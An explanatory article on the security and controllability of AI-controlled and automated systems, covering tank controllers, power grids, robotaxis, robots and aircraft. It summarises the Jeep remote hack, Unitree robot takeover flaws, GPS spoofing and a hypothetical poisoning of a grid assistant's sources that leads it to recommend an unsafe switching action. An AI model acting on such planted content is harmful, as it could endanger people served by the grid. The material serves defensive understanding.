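# Securing and stopping AI-controlled systems, from laptops to power grids

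## What does it mean for an AI-controlled system to be secure?

In an AI-controlled system, an AI controller (software that uses machine learning) sets or directly changes what a machine or industrial process does. Securing the system means keeping unauthorised parties from influencing it and ensuring that, when this fails, the operator can still stop or correct the system before harm follows. The operator is the person or organisation with the authority to command the system and the responsibility for how it runs.

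A laptop that crashes or is hacked may be "little more than a minor nuisance", according to *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of AI. It matters far more that software does what people want when it runs a car, an airplane, a pacemaker, an automated trading system or a power grid. The comparison is fair but coarse, because these five systems differ in important ways. Unlike a driver, for example, a pilot at cruising height cannot pull over and switch off. How to stop a hacked system depends largely on such differences.

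### Four kinds of robustness

The institute also published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which more than 8,000 people have signed. Its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". In the research agenda of the same title that accompanied the letter, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) divided the ways in which an AI system can fall short of that demand into four areas of research:

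- Verification asks how to prove that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?").
- Validity asks how to ensure that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviour or consequences ("Did I build the right system?").
- Security asks how to prevent intentional manipulation by unauthorised parties.
- Control asks how people can keep meaningful control of a system once it is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

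Russell and colleagues describe verification as proving that if a system's environment satisfies assumptions φ, then its behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Engineers have proved such results for substantial pieces of software, including a complete operating-system kernel, but a verified system can still fail if ψ is the wrong requirement or φ is false in the real world. A robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible can meet that requirement by dumping its container and collecting the same dirt again. When Russell and colleagues discuss false assumptions, they mainly have in mind environments that the designer knows only in part. An intruder is a worse problem, because an intruder can look for an assumption the proof depends on and make it false. For example, engineers might prove that a controller never lets a tank overflow, provided that the level readings are true.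 An intruder who can change the readings could then make the tank overflow despite the proof.

A system is compromised when an unauthorised party partly influences its software, inputs or credentials. To stop a compromised system, an operator needs both security and a means of control. An operator with no means of control cannot stop the system once an intruder gets past its security. If the stop command is not secured, an intruder can block it or send it themselves, and on a power grid a forged stop command may be all an attack requires. The command channel therefore needs its own protection, which must keep working after the defences around the main software have failed.

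Russell and colleagues treat security and control under separate headings. Under control, they discuss how far a human should stay involved and the handover between automated navigation and a human driver, for which they regard vehicles as a test-bed. They do not discuss an intruder who gets between the human and the machine, which is a problem of both security and control. A system that can cope with such an intruder is responsive, meaning that it receives its operator's commands, can verify that they are genuine, and carries them out in time to prevent harm.

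### The control loop

Knowing how a machine controls a physical process helps show where an intruder can interfere and where an operator can step in. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes the basic control loop. In a chemical tank, for example, a sensor measures the liquid level and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with the desired level, called the set point, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or a pump motor, makes the correction. This changes the level in the tank, and the sensor measures the change. These loops run continuously, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. They can also be nested, so that one loop supplies the set point for another.

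Because controllers can be nested, an AI may drive the actuator itself or choose the set point for a conventional controller below it. In the second case, a bad set point will still overfill the tank, even though the AI never operates the valve directly and the conventional controller works correctly. An intruder can also interfere in several places: the sensor reading, the controller's program, the set point, or the command on its way to the actuator. Operators in the control room may be unable to tell these apart, or may not notice anything wrong.

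In industry the controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves, breakers or motors. Operators use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software to monitor and control equipment spread over a wide area, as in pipelines, railways and electricity networks. A SCADA control centre collects data from its field devices at set intervals, and NIST gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples. With a 60-second interval, the operator's data can be a minute old.

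A programmable logic controller (PLC) that runs fixed logic is a conventional controller, so an attack on one is not an attack on AI. Such attacks are still evidence about the security of AI controllers, to the extent that AI controllers would use the same sensors, actuators and networks. Attacks in which the intruder uses AI as a tool are a separate category, because the target may contain no AI.

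PLCs and SCADA belong to operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and run physical processes. Office computing is information technology (IT). The two used to have little in common, because OT ran on specialised hardware with proprietary protocols and was isolated from other networks. Low-cost standard networking has since replaced much of the proprietary equipment, and much of OT is no longer isolated. IT security practices are still hard to apply to OT. An IT department that suspects trouble reboots the machine, but many industrial processes run continuously, and NIST notes that rebooting may be unacceptable there. IT staff install security updates promptly and often automatically, whereas in OT the vendor and the plant both have to test an update first, and the plant may have to schedule the outage days or weeks ahead. OT also commonly stays in use for 10 to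 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment, so a plant may depend on an operating system for which the vendor no longer issues patches.

### Safety and security

Engineers use "safety" and "security" for different things. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, define both terms in guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) that they wrote with seven partner agencies. They use "safety" to mean functional safety, the protection of people and property from a physical system that malfunctions. Security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems. A plant can have one without the other. For example, a furnace may have excellent safety cut-outs but still use a default password, so an intruder could log in and make it unsafe.

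Safety and security engineering also deal with different kinds of trouble. Safety engineering deals largely with parts that wear out or fail at random, and engineers can estimate how likely that is, but an intruder's choices have no such failure rate. *Fault Tolerance and the Five-Second Rule* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2015) points out that the strict certification of many computer-controlled physical systems usually assumes crash faults, in which a component simply stops. The paper instead assumes the much harder case of an adversary with complete control of some of the computers. A second controller protects well against random failure, but if it runs the same software as the first, the same intrusion may work on both. NIST accordingly warns that the redundancy built into SCADA systems may not be enough against a malicious attack.

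Many hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the process to a safe state when it passes a limit. Plants traditionally kept this system physically apart from the ordinary controls. Some modern designs let the two communicate, which gives operators more information but could also give an intruder a path from one to the other.

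NIST puts safety ahead of security when the two conflict, stating that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." A screen that locks after three wrong passwords is sensible in an office, but in a control room it could stop an operator from entering a critical command during an emergency. NIST asks for access to OT to be strictly controlled without hampering the people who need to operate it.

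### Six systems compared

The table below compares the laptop and the institute's five other examples. The timings are order-of-magnitude estimates meant to show how the systems differ. The pacemaker and trading rows in particular rest on general reasoning about such systems.

| System | What a wrong command does | How fast harm follows | Is "off" safe? | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Exposes, alters or locks files | Seconds to months, rarely physical | Yes, apart from unsaved work | The owner or employer |
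| Pacemaker | Paces the heart wrongly, or withholds a needed beat | Seconds, in a patient who depends on it | Not for such a patient | The clinic that programs the device |
| Trading system | Places orders that nobody intended | Seconds to minutes, in money | Usually, though open positions remain exposed to the market | The trading firm |
| Car | Steers, brakes or accelerates wrongly | About a second at speed | Only once the car has stopped clear of traffic | The driver, or the company running a driverless fleet |
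| Aircraft | Moves control surfaces or changes thrust wrongly | Seconds or longer, depending on height and speed | Not in flight | The airline, through its crew |
| Power grid | Opens breakers or disconnects generators | Seconds to minutes once failures begin to spread | No, since a blackout is itself a harm | The utility or network operator |

How quickly a system can do damage doesn't determine whether it can be safely turned off. A trading system can do damage very quickly, but its owner can usually halt it. Operators of a power grid may have more time to respond, but they can't shut it off without causing harm. A grid can also run into trouble without receiving a wrong command. NIST describes how the loss of a microwave link used by a SCADA system could leave operators unable to monitor or control part of a network. A large generating unit then goes offline, a substation loses power,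 and the imbalance spreads into a wide blackout that may also disrupt water treatment, refineries and pipelines. Cutting off a suspect network connection, the standard first step with a hacked laptop, can therefore be dangerous on a grid.

The last column simplifies some cases. The patient carries the pacemaker, but the clinic can change its settings. The passenger in a driverless taxi is the person at risk but may have no authority over the car beyond requesting a stop.

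### The time budget

Whether a system is responsive is a question about time as well as authority. Four things have to happen before harm does, and their durations add up:

**time to detect + time to decide + time to deliver the command + time to act < time to harm**

Process engineers have used a similar sum for years, and the right-hand side corresponds to what they call process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, an entry from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, gives the definition in the functional-safety standard IEC 61508, which is the period between a failure and the hazardous event if the safety function does nothing. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022), a briefing note on automatic shutdown functions, measures from the later point when the process crosses the trip point, because the time of the original failure may be impossible to establish. Either starting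 point works if both sides of the inequality use it. For attacks, the earlier one is more informative because it includes the time before anyone notices anything.

In a slow case with illustrative numbers, a tank can hold 100 cubic metres of a harmful liquid and currently contains 70. An intruder shuts the outlet while the inlet pump keeps adding one cubic metre a minute, so the tank will overflow in 30 minutes. The high-level alarm sounds after 20 minutes, when the tank reaches 90 cubic metres. The operator then needs four minutes to understand the alarm and choose a response, the SCADA system takes up to one minute to deliver the command, and the inlet valve takes one minute to close. The inlet is therefore closed within 26 minutes, at least four minutes before the tank would overflow.

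Small changes undo this. If the intruder also doubles the pump rate, the tank overflows after 15 minutes and the alarm sounds after 10. The remaining steps still take six minutes, so the valve closes a minute too late. An intruder has a reason to push the process towards its fastest failure, whereas a random fault would do so only by chance. The intruder could also freeze the level reading at 70. The alarm would then never sound, and nobody would detect the problem until someone walked past the tank, even if the rest of the chain worked perfectly. This is the argument for a second level switch, independent of the first, that cuts power to the pump motor directly.

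Equipment also slows with age, as valves stick and sensors foul. Dearden therefore requires the combined response time of the sensor, logic and final actuator at the end of their service life to be less than the process safety time minus any delay from imprecision in the trip setting. The usual rule of thumb is cruder and allows a new system half the process safety time. Dearden calculates that this leaves room for the response time to double, which over ten years means growth of about 7% a year compounded, or 10% a year if the growth is linear. For equipment with no particular tendency to foul, he suggests allowing 0.5% to 2% a year, though he offers these figures "for want of anything better". At the 7% rate, the one-minute valve takes two minutes after ten years and the tank's margin falls from four minutes to three. The method does not allow for someone deliberately slowing a valve.

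A car's operator has far less than 30 minutes. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a false steering command pushes a car on a motorway sideways at 3 metres per second squared, with a barrier 1.5 metres away. The car reaches the barrier in one second. The correction has to begin earlier than that, because the car needs time to lose its sideways speed. If the correction is as strong as the original push, it has to begin within about 0.7 seconds. An attentive driver with both hands on the wheel might take half a second to notice, half a second to decide and 0.2 seconds to turn the wheel back. That adds up to 1.2 seconds, by which time the car has hit the barrier. A remote operator would take longer, because the video and command links add delay. An automatic monitor inside the car that needs 0.3 seconds to detect the drift, decide and start steering back stops the drift after about a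 quarter of a metre.

This complicates the usual advice to keep a human in the loop. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend limiting active control of OT by AI without a human in the loop, and they warn that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. That warning is a reason why the recommendation, though sound for the tank, cannot be enough for the car. A person who has to notice the problem and approve a response will be too late, however well trained. The first response has to be automatic, though people can set its limits beforehand and take over afterwards. The agencies also call for a failsafe that returns an AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual operation. This suits fast systems better, provided that the switch to conventional automation does not wait for a person.

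Time to harm exists because physical things resist sudden change. An aircraft has inertia and flies within a fairly wide envelope of safe conditions, so a brief malfunction will not push it out. Chen and colleagues build on this with bounded-time recovery, which allows a computer system under attack to produce wrong outputs for at most R seconds after each new fault. If an intruder holds several computers, R must be shorter than D, the time after which damage can occur, because the intruder can use the computers one after another. With three compromised computers and a recovery time of six seconds each, the system could produce 18 seconds of bad output even if every recovery was on time. Chen and colleagues therefore set R = D/f, where f is the largest number of computers that the design expects to fail. For three computers and a six-second deadline, that leaves two seconds for each recovery.

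Their paper argues for the idea and sketches a method that assumes a fixed workload and a known limit on the number of compromised computers. The unsolved problems it lists include detecting faults when an adversary deliberately delays the detector. *Bounded-time recovery for distributed real-time systems* (Gandhi, Roth and colleagues, 2020), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, explores the idea for crash faults. These are easier to handle because the computer stops working and nobody is using it to send false commands.

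## How much physical equipment does AI control today?

Machine learning drives several thousand robotaxis on public roads, but most of the equipment in power stations, factories and airliners still follows fixed rules that engineers wrote. In industrial plants, AI mostly monitors the equipment and makes recommendations to operators. How much an intruder could do through an AI system depends heavily on how much control the system has over the machine.

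### Three degrees of authority

AI can have three degrees of authority over a physical process:

- Advising: the AI makes a prediction or recommendation, and a person decides whether to act on it.
- Adjusting: the AI changes set points, such as a target temperature, within limits that people have fixed. A conventional controller then does the rest.
- Acting: the AI itself sends commands to the steering, brakes, valves or breakers.

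Only AI that adjusts or acts is an AI controller, but AI that just advises can still move equipment through a person who trusts it. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe an invented but realistic case in which a grid company uses an AI assistant that looks things up in manuals, incident tickets and supplier notices. An intruder tampers with one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. An operator who is short of time accepts it because it looks like normal procedure, so the intruder changes the state of the grid even though the assistant isn't connected to any breaker.

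People can play different roles around AI systems that have the same degree of authority. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes four such roles as ideal types. With a human in the loop, the system cannot proceed until someone approves. With a human on the loop, it proceeds by itself, but someone can interrupt or override it. A system can also run with no routine human involvement, or people can set its goals and limits and let it work within them. An AI that adjusts a cooling system could wait for approval of every change or run all night unattended. If an intruder takes over the AI and each change needs approval, the intruder still has to get a bad command past a person. If people can only override the AI, the command takes effect first, and someone has to notice it in time.

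### Machines that run on fixed logic

Automatic control is much older than machine learning, and much of it uses none. An airliner's autopilot uses fixed formulas to correct the plane's height or heading to the value the crew selected, and it does not learn from earlier flights. Most PLCs work in a similar way. Engineers often program them in ladder logic, a graphical language of conditions and outputs. For example, a rule might close an inlet valve whenever a level switch is on. An engineer can read the program and work out what it will do for any input. That is much harder with a learned model, whose behaviour comes from its training data.

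Any count of AI in industry depends on the definition. CISA and ASD's ACSC define AI broadly enough to include ladder logic, which they class as AI without machine learning, and some safety instrumented systems. By that definition, almost every automated plant already uses AI. Counting only software that uses machine learning gives a far smaller number. The agencies concentrate on this software because it brings the new security problems. They also caution that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial equipment, which helps explain why plants still use fixed logic.

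### AI in industrial plants

The December 2025 guidance from the two agencies and their seven partners lists uses of AI according to the Purdue model, a common way of dividing a plant's computers into levels. Level 0 is the equipment that touches the physical process, and levels 4 and 5 are the company's business networks. Predictive machine-learning models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The table below summarises the list and adds a last column showing the authority AI would normally have in each use.

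| Level | Equipment | Example uses of AI | Authority over equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models or reveal unusual behaviour | None |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models that help detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state | Possibly direct |
| 2 | SCADA and other supervision of one process or line | Spotting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators | Advice |
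| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and recommending actions | Advice |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Improving business processes, and analysing plant and office data for threats | None directly |

Most of these uses are advisory. Level 1 is the main exception, but even there the models classify data, and their effect depends on what the PLC does with the result. A model changes the process if the PLC automatically sheds load in response to its output, but not if the PLC only raises an alarm. The agencies also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

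The list covers both established and potential uses and doesn't give the number of plants for any of them. It is therefore weak evidence of how much equipment AI already controls, though good evidence of where engineers expect AI to fit. Owners may find it hard to tell how much of their equipment AI controls, because suppliers now build AI into some OT devices. Some of these devices may need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise owners to inventory their AI components and demand details from suppliers. They also expect more devices to include AI that can modify the control of a process, which would shift some of this equipment from advising to adjusting or acting.

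Limiting the authority of an AI used for predictive maintenance can protect a plant. In the agencies' monitoring example, the AI has read-only access to plant data and recommends when to take equipment out of service. An intruder who took over that AI could not send commands to the machines, but could still cause damage by hiding a developing fault so that nobody repaired it. In a separate fictional assessment, the agencies consider an AI meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk they list is that staff replace equipment too early. A missed failure could be much worse, and an intruder would have more reason to cause one.

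### Data centres and power grids

Data-centre cooling is the best-known case of AI moving from giving advice to controlling equipment. In 2016 Google and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, announced that they had used machine learning to recommend settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. In 2018 they announced that the system was applying the settings itself, within safety limits defined by the operators. Staff supervised it and could return to conventional control. This information comes from the company's own announcements.

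The change removed the person between the model and the machine. After that, only the automatic limits could stop a bad setting, unless someone was watching closely enough to step in.

Power grids are harder to classify because whether a forecasting model advises or controls depends on what uses its forecasts. Forecasting is one of the oldest uses of statistical models in infrastructure, and the agencies note that some suppliers now offer models that predict grid frequency. Grid operators must match generation to demand, and they decide which generators to run, a task called dispatch, partly from forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. The model advises if an engineer reviews the forecast before making that decision, but in practice it adjusts set points if dispatch software takes the forecast automatically and sends new targets to the generators. An intruder who could falsify the forecast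 would have some influence over the generators without touching the dispatch software.

Sharma and Pursiainen consider full automation suitable for the fastest tasks on a grid, provided that the design ensures functional safety. Their examples include balancing loads within milliseconds and stopping electrical failures from spreading, where people are too slow to help. This is a recommendation, and they do not report how many grids use learned models this way.

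### Robotaxis

AI acts most directly in robotaxis, which operate in public. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It does not publish exact fleet figures (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*), but its safety recalls give an indication because it must tell the regulator how many vehicles each one may affect. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). An earlier recall, which the US road-safety regulator acknowledged in June (NHTSA, 2026), covered 3,871 units but applied only to the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system.

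Waymo put its fleet at 3,000 vehicles in February, and by the end of November it had 4,488, an increase of about half in nine months. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that the company had an interim target of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. To meet that target, Waymo would have had to add about 3,500 cars in December, more than twice as many as it had added since February.

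The cars are concentrated in a few cities. Bloomberg estimates from September 2026, reproduced by Herger, put more than 1,200 in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, with smaller fleets in cities such as Austin, Atlanta and Miami. The Los Angeles Times' later *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* gives more than 1,000 for Los Angeles. Herger counts 13 metropolitan areas with a commercial service, while UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (2026) reports 15 major cities in eight states and more than half a million paid rides a week.

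California's regulator collects its own ride figures. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. The cars had no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drove. Ride counts leave out those miles, even though an empty car can still hit someone.

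These figures cover only one company. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox also run self-driving vehicles in the United States, and Chinese companies such as Baidu have their own fleets, so the world total is higher. A few thousand cars are still a tiny fraction of the vehicles on the road, but they matter for security because many of them share the same software. A flaw in that software may be present in every vehicle that runs it, so an intruder might be able to take over many cars instead of one.

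### What remote staff can do

Robotaxi companies employ people who help the cars remotely. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's staff answer questions that a car sends them, and the driving system decides whether to accept each answer. The staff do not watch the cars continuously, so a human is not always ready to take the wheel.

Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, they worked from centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only a specialist US team, which handled crashes and other incidents, could move a stopped car.

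Distance would also limit what the agents could do in an emergency. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, so a round trip takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. In the motorway example above, the correction had to begin within about 0.7 seconds. That would leave a remote agent 0.2 to 0.4 seconds to notice the problem and decide, while the attentive driver needed one second.

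Other companies give their remote staff different powers. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, is the main comparison and draws on answers from seven American companies in 2026. Tesla's staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. All seven companies refused to say how often remote staff intervene, so outsiders can't tell how much the cars depend on human help.

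Every company also assured the senator's office that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but federal accident investigators found that a Waymo vehicle had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The agent made an honest mistake, but the case suggests that an intruder impersonating an agent might also get a car to do something unsafe, because a car can reject bad advice only if it can detect that the advice is wrong.

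### Language models that staff use without approval

Employees have also brought language models into infrastructure companies without their organisation's approval, a practice researchers call shadow AI. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 managers and specialists at 27 Australian organisations in communications, energy, and water and sewerage for *From Frontier to Shadow AI*. All but one of the organisations reported such use, and the exception had blocked unapproved tools early. One interviewee estimated that close to 80 or 90% of staff used unapproved tools.

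Staff mainly used public chatbots to write and summarise documents, look up regulations and get help with code. Nobody reported unapproved AI agents or use in safety-critical work, so the study offers no evidence that chatbots were operating pumps or breakers. Some employees had uploaded engineering drawings, which shows how information about a plant can leak. CISA and ASD's ACSC count engineering records such as logic diagrams and schematics among the data most valuable to an attacker, because these records stay useful for years.

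The finding that nobody used agents is less certain than the finding that chatbots are common, because the interviewees were mostly senior staff describing what they knew of their own organisations, and managers may not see unapproved use. One interviewee described employees who had built their own systems for querying documents with a language model. Management found out only when the employees wanted to share them. Others said that suppliers had switched on AI features in approved software before anyone had assessed the risk, and that some administrators, who can install whatever they like, had deployed tools without asking.

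## How are cars, aircraft and robots taken over or misled?

An attacker can make a vehicle or robot do the wrong thing by breaking into its software, by giving its sensors false signals or, if a language model helps steer it, by placing written instructions in view of its camera. Airlines deal with false satellite-navigation signals every day. The evidence for the other attacks comes mainly from researchers who tried them on test equipment or with the driver's consent.

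### From the touch screen to the brakes

A car contains many small computers that exchange messages over a shared network, usually a controller area network (CAN) bus. One message might report a wheel's speed, and another might request more brake pressure. Basic CAN gives the receiving computer no way to check who sent a message, so any computer with access to the bus can imitate another. From 2010 onwards, several researchers used forged messages to affect cars' physical systems. Critics objected that an attacker would have to be close to the car, and that someone who can reach the wiring could also cut a brake line.

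Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, answered that objection with a standard 2014 Jeep Cherokee. They got in through Uconnect, the car's touch-screen entertainment and information ("infotainment") system, which had a mobile data connection. According to CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, some Uconnect systems appeared to have services listening for connections on the Sprint mobile network. An attacker needed access to that network but could be far from the car. Infotainment systems have ordinary reasons to exchange data with the rest of a car, and from Uconnect the researchers reached the computers that carry out driving commands.

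Andy Greenberg, a reporter for Wired, volunteered to drive the Jeep on a highway while Valasek and Miller attacked it. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* describes how they cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and how the Jeep ended up in a ditch. Greenberg was at the wheel but could not prevent this once the brakes stopped responding. Fortune (2015) quotes him as saying that their software could also send commands to the steering. In their own summary, Valasek and Miller claim physical control of only "some aspects of the vehicle". CERT/CC adds that the manufacturer's safety systems made such an attack harder but did not fully prevent it.

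Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers hacked a Jeep remotely, according to eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely* (2015). The researchers had shown the attack on one car, but many others had the same equipment. CERT/CC points to a 2011 paper in which researchers had already gained remote control of some physical functions. The public demonstration on a highway seems to have done more to bring about a recall than the earlier academic result.

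None of this required AI in the Jeep. In a car with an AI controller, an intruder who can send false commands on the internal network doesn't need to deceive the AI.

Infotainment systems are still a common target. Pwn2Own Automotive is an annual contest in which researchers win prizes for breaking into automotive products through zero-days, flaws that the manufacturer did not know about. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that the organisers paid $1,047,000 for 76 unique zero-days over three days in January 2026. A year earlier, they paid $886,250 for 49 (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025*, 2025). The number of zero-days found rose by 55%, but this is poor evidence that cars became less secure, because the count also depends on how many teams enter and which products the organisers choose.

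The 2026 Pwn2Own Automotive contest opened with 30 entries. The systems that contestants hacked that day included infotainment units from Tesla, Sony and Alpine and equipment for charging electric cars, according to Help Net Security's *Tesla, Sony, and Alpine systems compromised on day one of Pwn2Own Automotive* (2026). One team used a memory error to gain full administrative ("root") control of an Alpine unit, while another ran out of time trying to hack a Kenwood unit, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (2026).

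Breaking into an infotainment unit was only the first half of Valasek and Miller's attack. Whether an intruder can then reach the brakes depends on how well the carmaker has separated them from the infotainment unit, and taking over the unit does not in itself test that separation. The contest shows that skilled teams can regularly break into connected components, so carmakers should assume that someone will get into the touch screen and design the barrier behind it accordingly.

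### Robots that could infect each other

Attackers can take over some robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw they called UniPwn in the Bluetooth feature that owners use to connect a robot to Wi-Fi. It affects the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes the resulting access as complete. An attacker within Bluetooth range can exploit the flaw without a cable or a password from the owner.

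UniPwn combined several ordinary mistakes. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* lists encryption keys built into the software, a weak check on who is connecting, and unsafe handling of commands. Because of the last flaw, a robot could run text from its Wi-Fi settings as a command with full privileges. Many models had this flaw because Unitree's robots use firmware derived from the same original code, according to the US government's National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2025-35027* (2025).

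Makris and Finisterre warned that the flaw was "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could find other Unitree robots nearby and infect them without anyone's help. TechRadar notes that actual spread would depend on how owners configure, update and operate their robots. Bluetooth's short range would also slow a worm down. The risk would be much greater in a laboratory or warehouse with twenty of these robots in one room than in a home with only one.

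A year later Unitree still had similar problems. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take over the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid. One starts over Bluetooth and gives the attacker full control of the computer that controls the robot's movement. When the report appeared in late August, The Hacker News could not identify any firmware release that Unitree had confirmed as a fix, so owners did not know which version to install.

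An intruder with full control of the movement computer could make a robot walk into someone, and could also disable the software that receives the owner's stop command.

### False positions in the air

An attacker can interfere with satellite navigation without getting into the aircraft's software. A receiver calculates its position and the exact time from signals sent by GPS or similar satellite systems. The signals travel more than 20,000 kilometres and arrive so weak that a much closer transmitter can easily overpower them (Hunt, 2026, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*). Jamming drowns out the signals so that the receiver cannot use them. Spoofing sends counterfeit signals that make the receiver calculate a false position or time.

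The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, considers spoofing a greater safety risk than jamming. Crews usually notice jamming at once because their equipment stops receiving, but IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) warns that a false position sometimes triggers no cockpit alert. IATA also says that military forces are the biggest source of deliberate interference that seriously affects civil aviation. Much of the interference occurs around conflict zones, where militaries use jamming and spoofing against drones and other targets, so an airliner can lose its GPS position even though nobody meant to attack it.

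A false position affects other aircraft systems as well as the map. The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with stored data about the ground, so a false position can trigger a "pull up" warning at a safe height or, as IATA notes, prevent a warning when the crew needs one. Spoofing can also disrupt the aircraft's clocks, its weather radar and the position it broadcasts to others. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover.

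Sometimes a spoofed GPS receiver does not recover before landing. GPS World's *GNSS spoofing threatens airline safety, alarming pilots and aviation officials* describes a United Airlines flight from New Delhi to Newark in August 2024 that encountered spoofing near the Black Sea. Its GPS position stayed wrong for the rest of the flight and eventually showed the aircraft in the Atlantic Ocean. The crew used other navigation equipment and landed safely.

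The most consistent worldwide figures come from IATA, which collects data recorded by the aircraft of more than 300 operators rather than relying on pilots' reports. National figures can look very different. The table compares IATA's rates with the number of GPS disruptions that Latvia's air navigation service recorded, from BB.lv's *GPS-помех над Латвией стало меньше, но проблема не исчезла* (2026).

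| Period | GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights (IATA) | Cases of GPS interference in Latvian airspace (BB.lv) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 | Not given |
| 2022 | 30.9 | 26 |
| 2023 | 39.9 | 342 |
| 2024 | 56.1 | 820 |
| 2025 | 57.1 (provisional) | 1,276 |
| January to October 2026 | Not given | 848 |

IATA's rate doubled in four years, although it hardly rose in 2025. The number of cases in Latvia grew almost fiftyfold between 2022 and 2025. In the first ten months of 2026 there were 848, down 27.7% from the same months of 2025 but still far more than in the whole of either 2022 or 2023. Latvia's decline is weak evidence about other regions. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), listed 43 affected regions of airspace for the week to 25 November, led by Ankara, and marked six of them for spoofing.

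IATA's rate leaves out some of the most worrying cases, because it counts lost signals and a spoofed receiver may still appear to be working. IATA is developing a separate measure for spoofing. EASA looks for pairs of reported positions too far apart for an aircraft to have flown between them in the time available. This method catches sudden jumps but might miss a false position that drifts slowly. According to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which relays an article in Aviation Week, EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. The article also gives an estimate that actual cases are 50 times more common than reported ones, which would mean about 300,000 a year, though a multiplier this large makes the total very uncertain.

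### How crews cope

Pilots can also find their position without GPS. Inertial instruments track the aircraft's movement from a known starting point, radio beacons on the ground give bearings and distances, and air traffic controllers can direct a crew by radar. IATA advises crews to compare these sources with GPS and to check their location with controllers before trying to fix anything. It also recommends checking before departure that routes and landing procedures that don't need satellite navigation are available. In July EASA (2026) added standard phrases to its safety bulletin for pilots and controllers to use when interference occurs.

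On 9 November 2026, seven aircraft on their way to Schiphol Airport, near Amsterdam, reported losing reliable GPS, and Dutch air traffic control considered jamming the likely cause. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) puts the total at about 50 aircraft. UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) gives a higher figure for an area that also includes Belgium and parts of England and Germany. The interference lasted about 20 minutes and disrupted landing approaches that use satellite navigation. All seven aircraft landed safely. Two analyses suggest that the transmitter was at sea, 150 to 200 kilometres north of the island of Texel, but investigators have not established who operated it.

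The backups help because a false satellite signal does not change what a radio beacon transmits. But they are not always fully independent of satellite signals. Many aircraft combine satellite and inertial data into a single position, and EASA lists errors in that combined position among the possible symptoms of spoofing. A crew that compares GPS with a position already partly based on GPS may find that the two agree and wrongly conclude that both are right.

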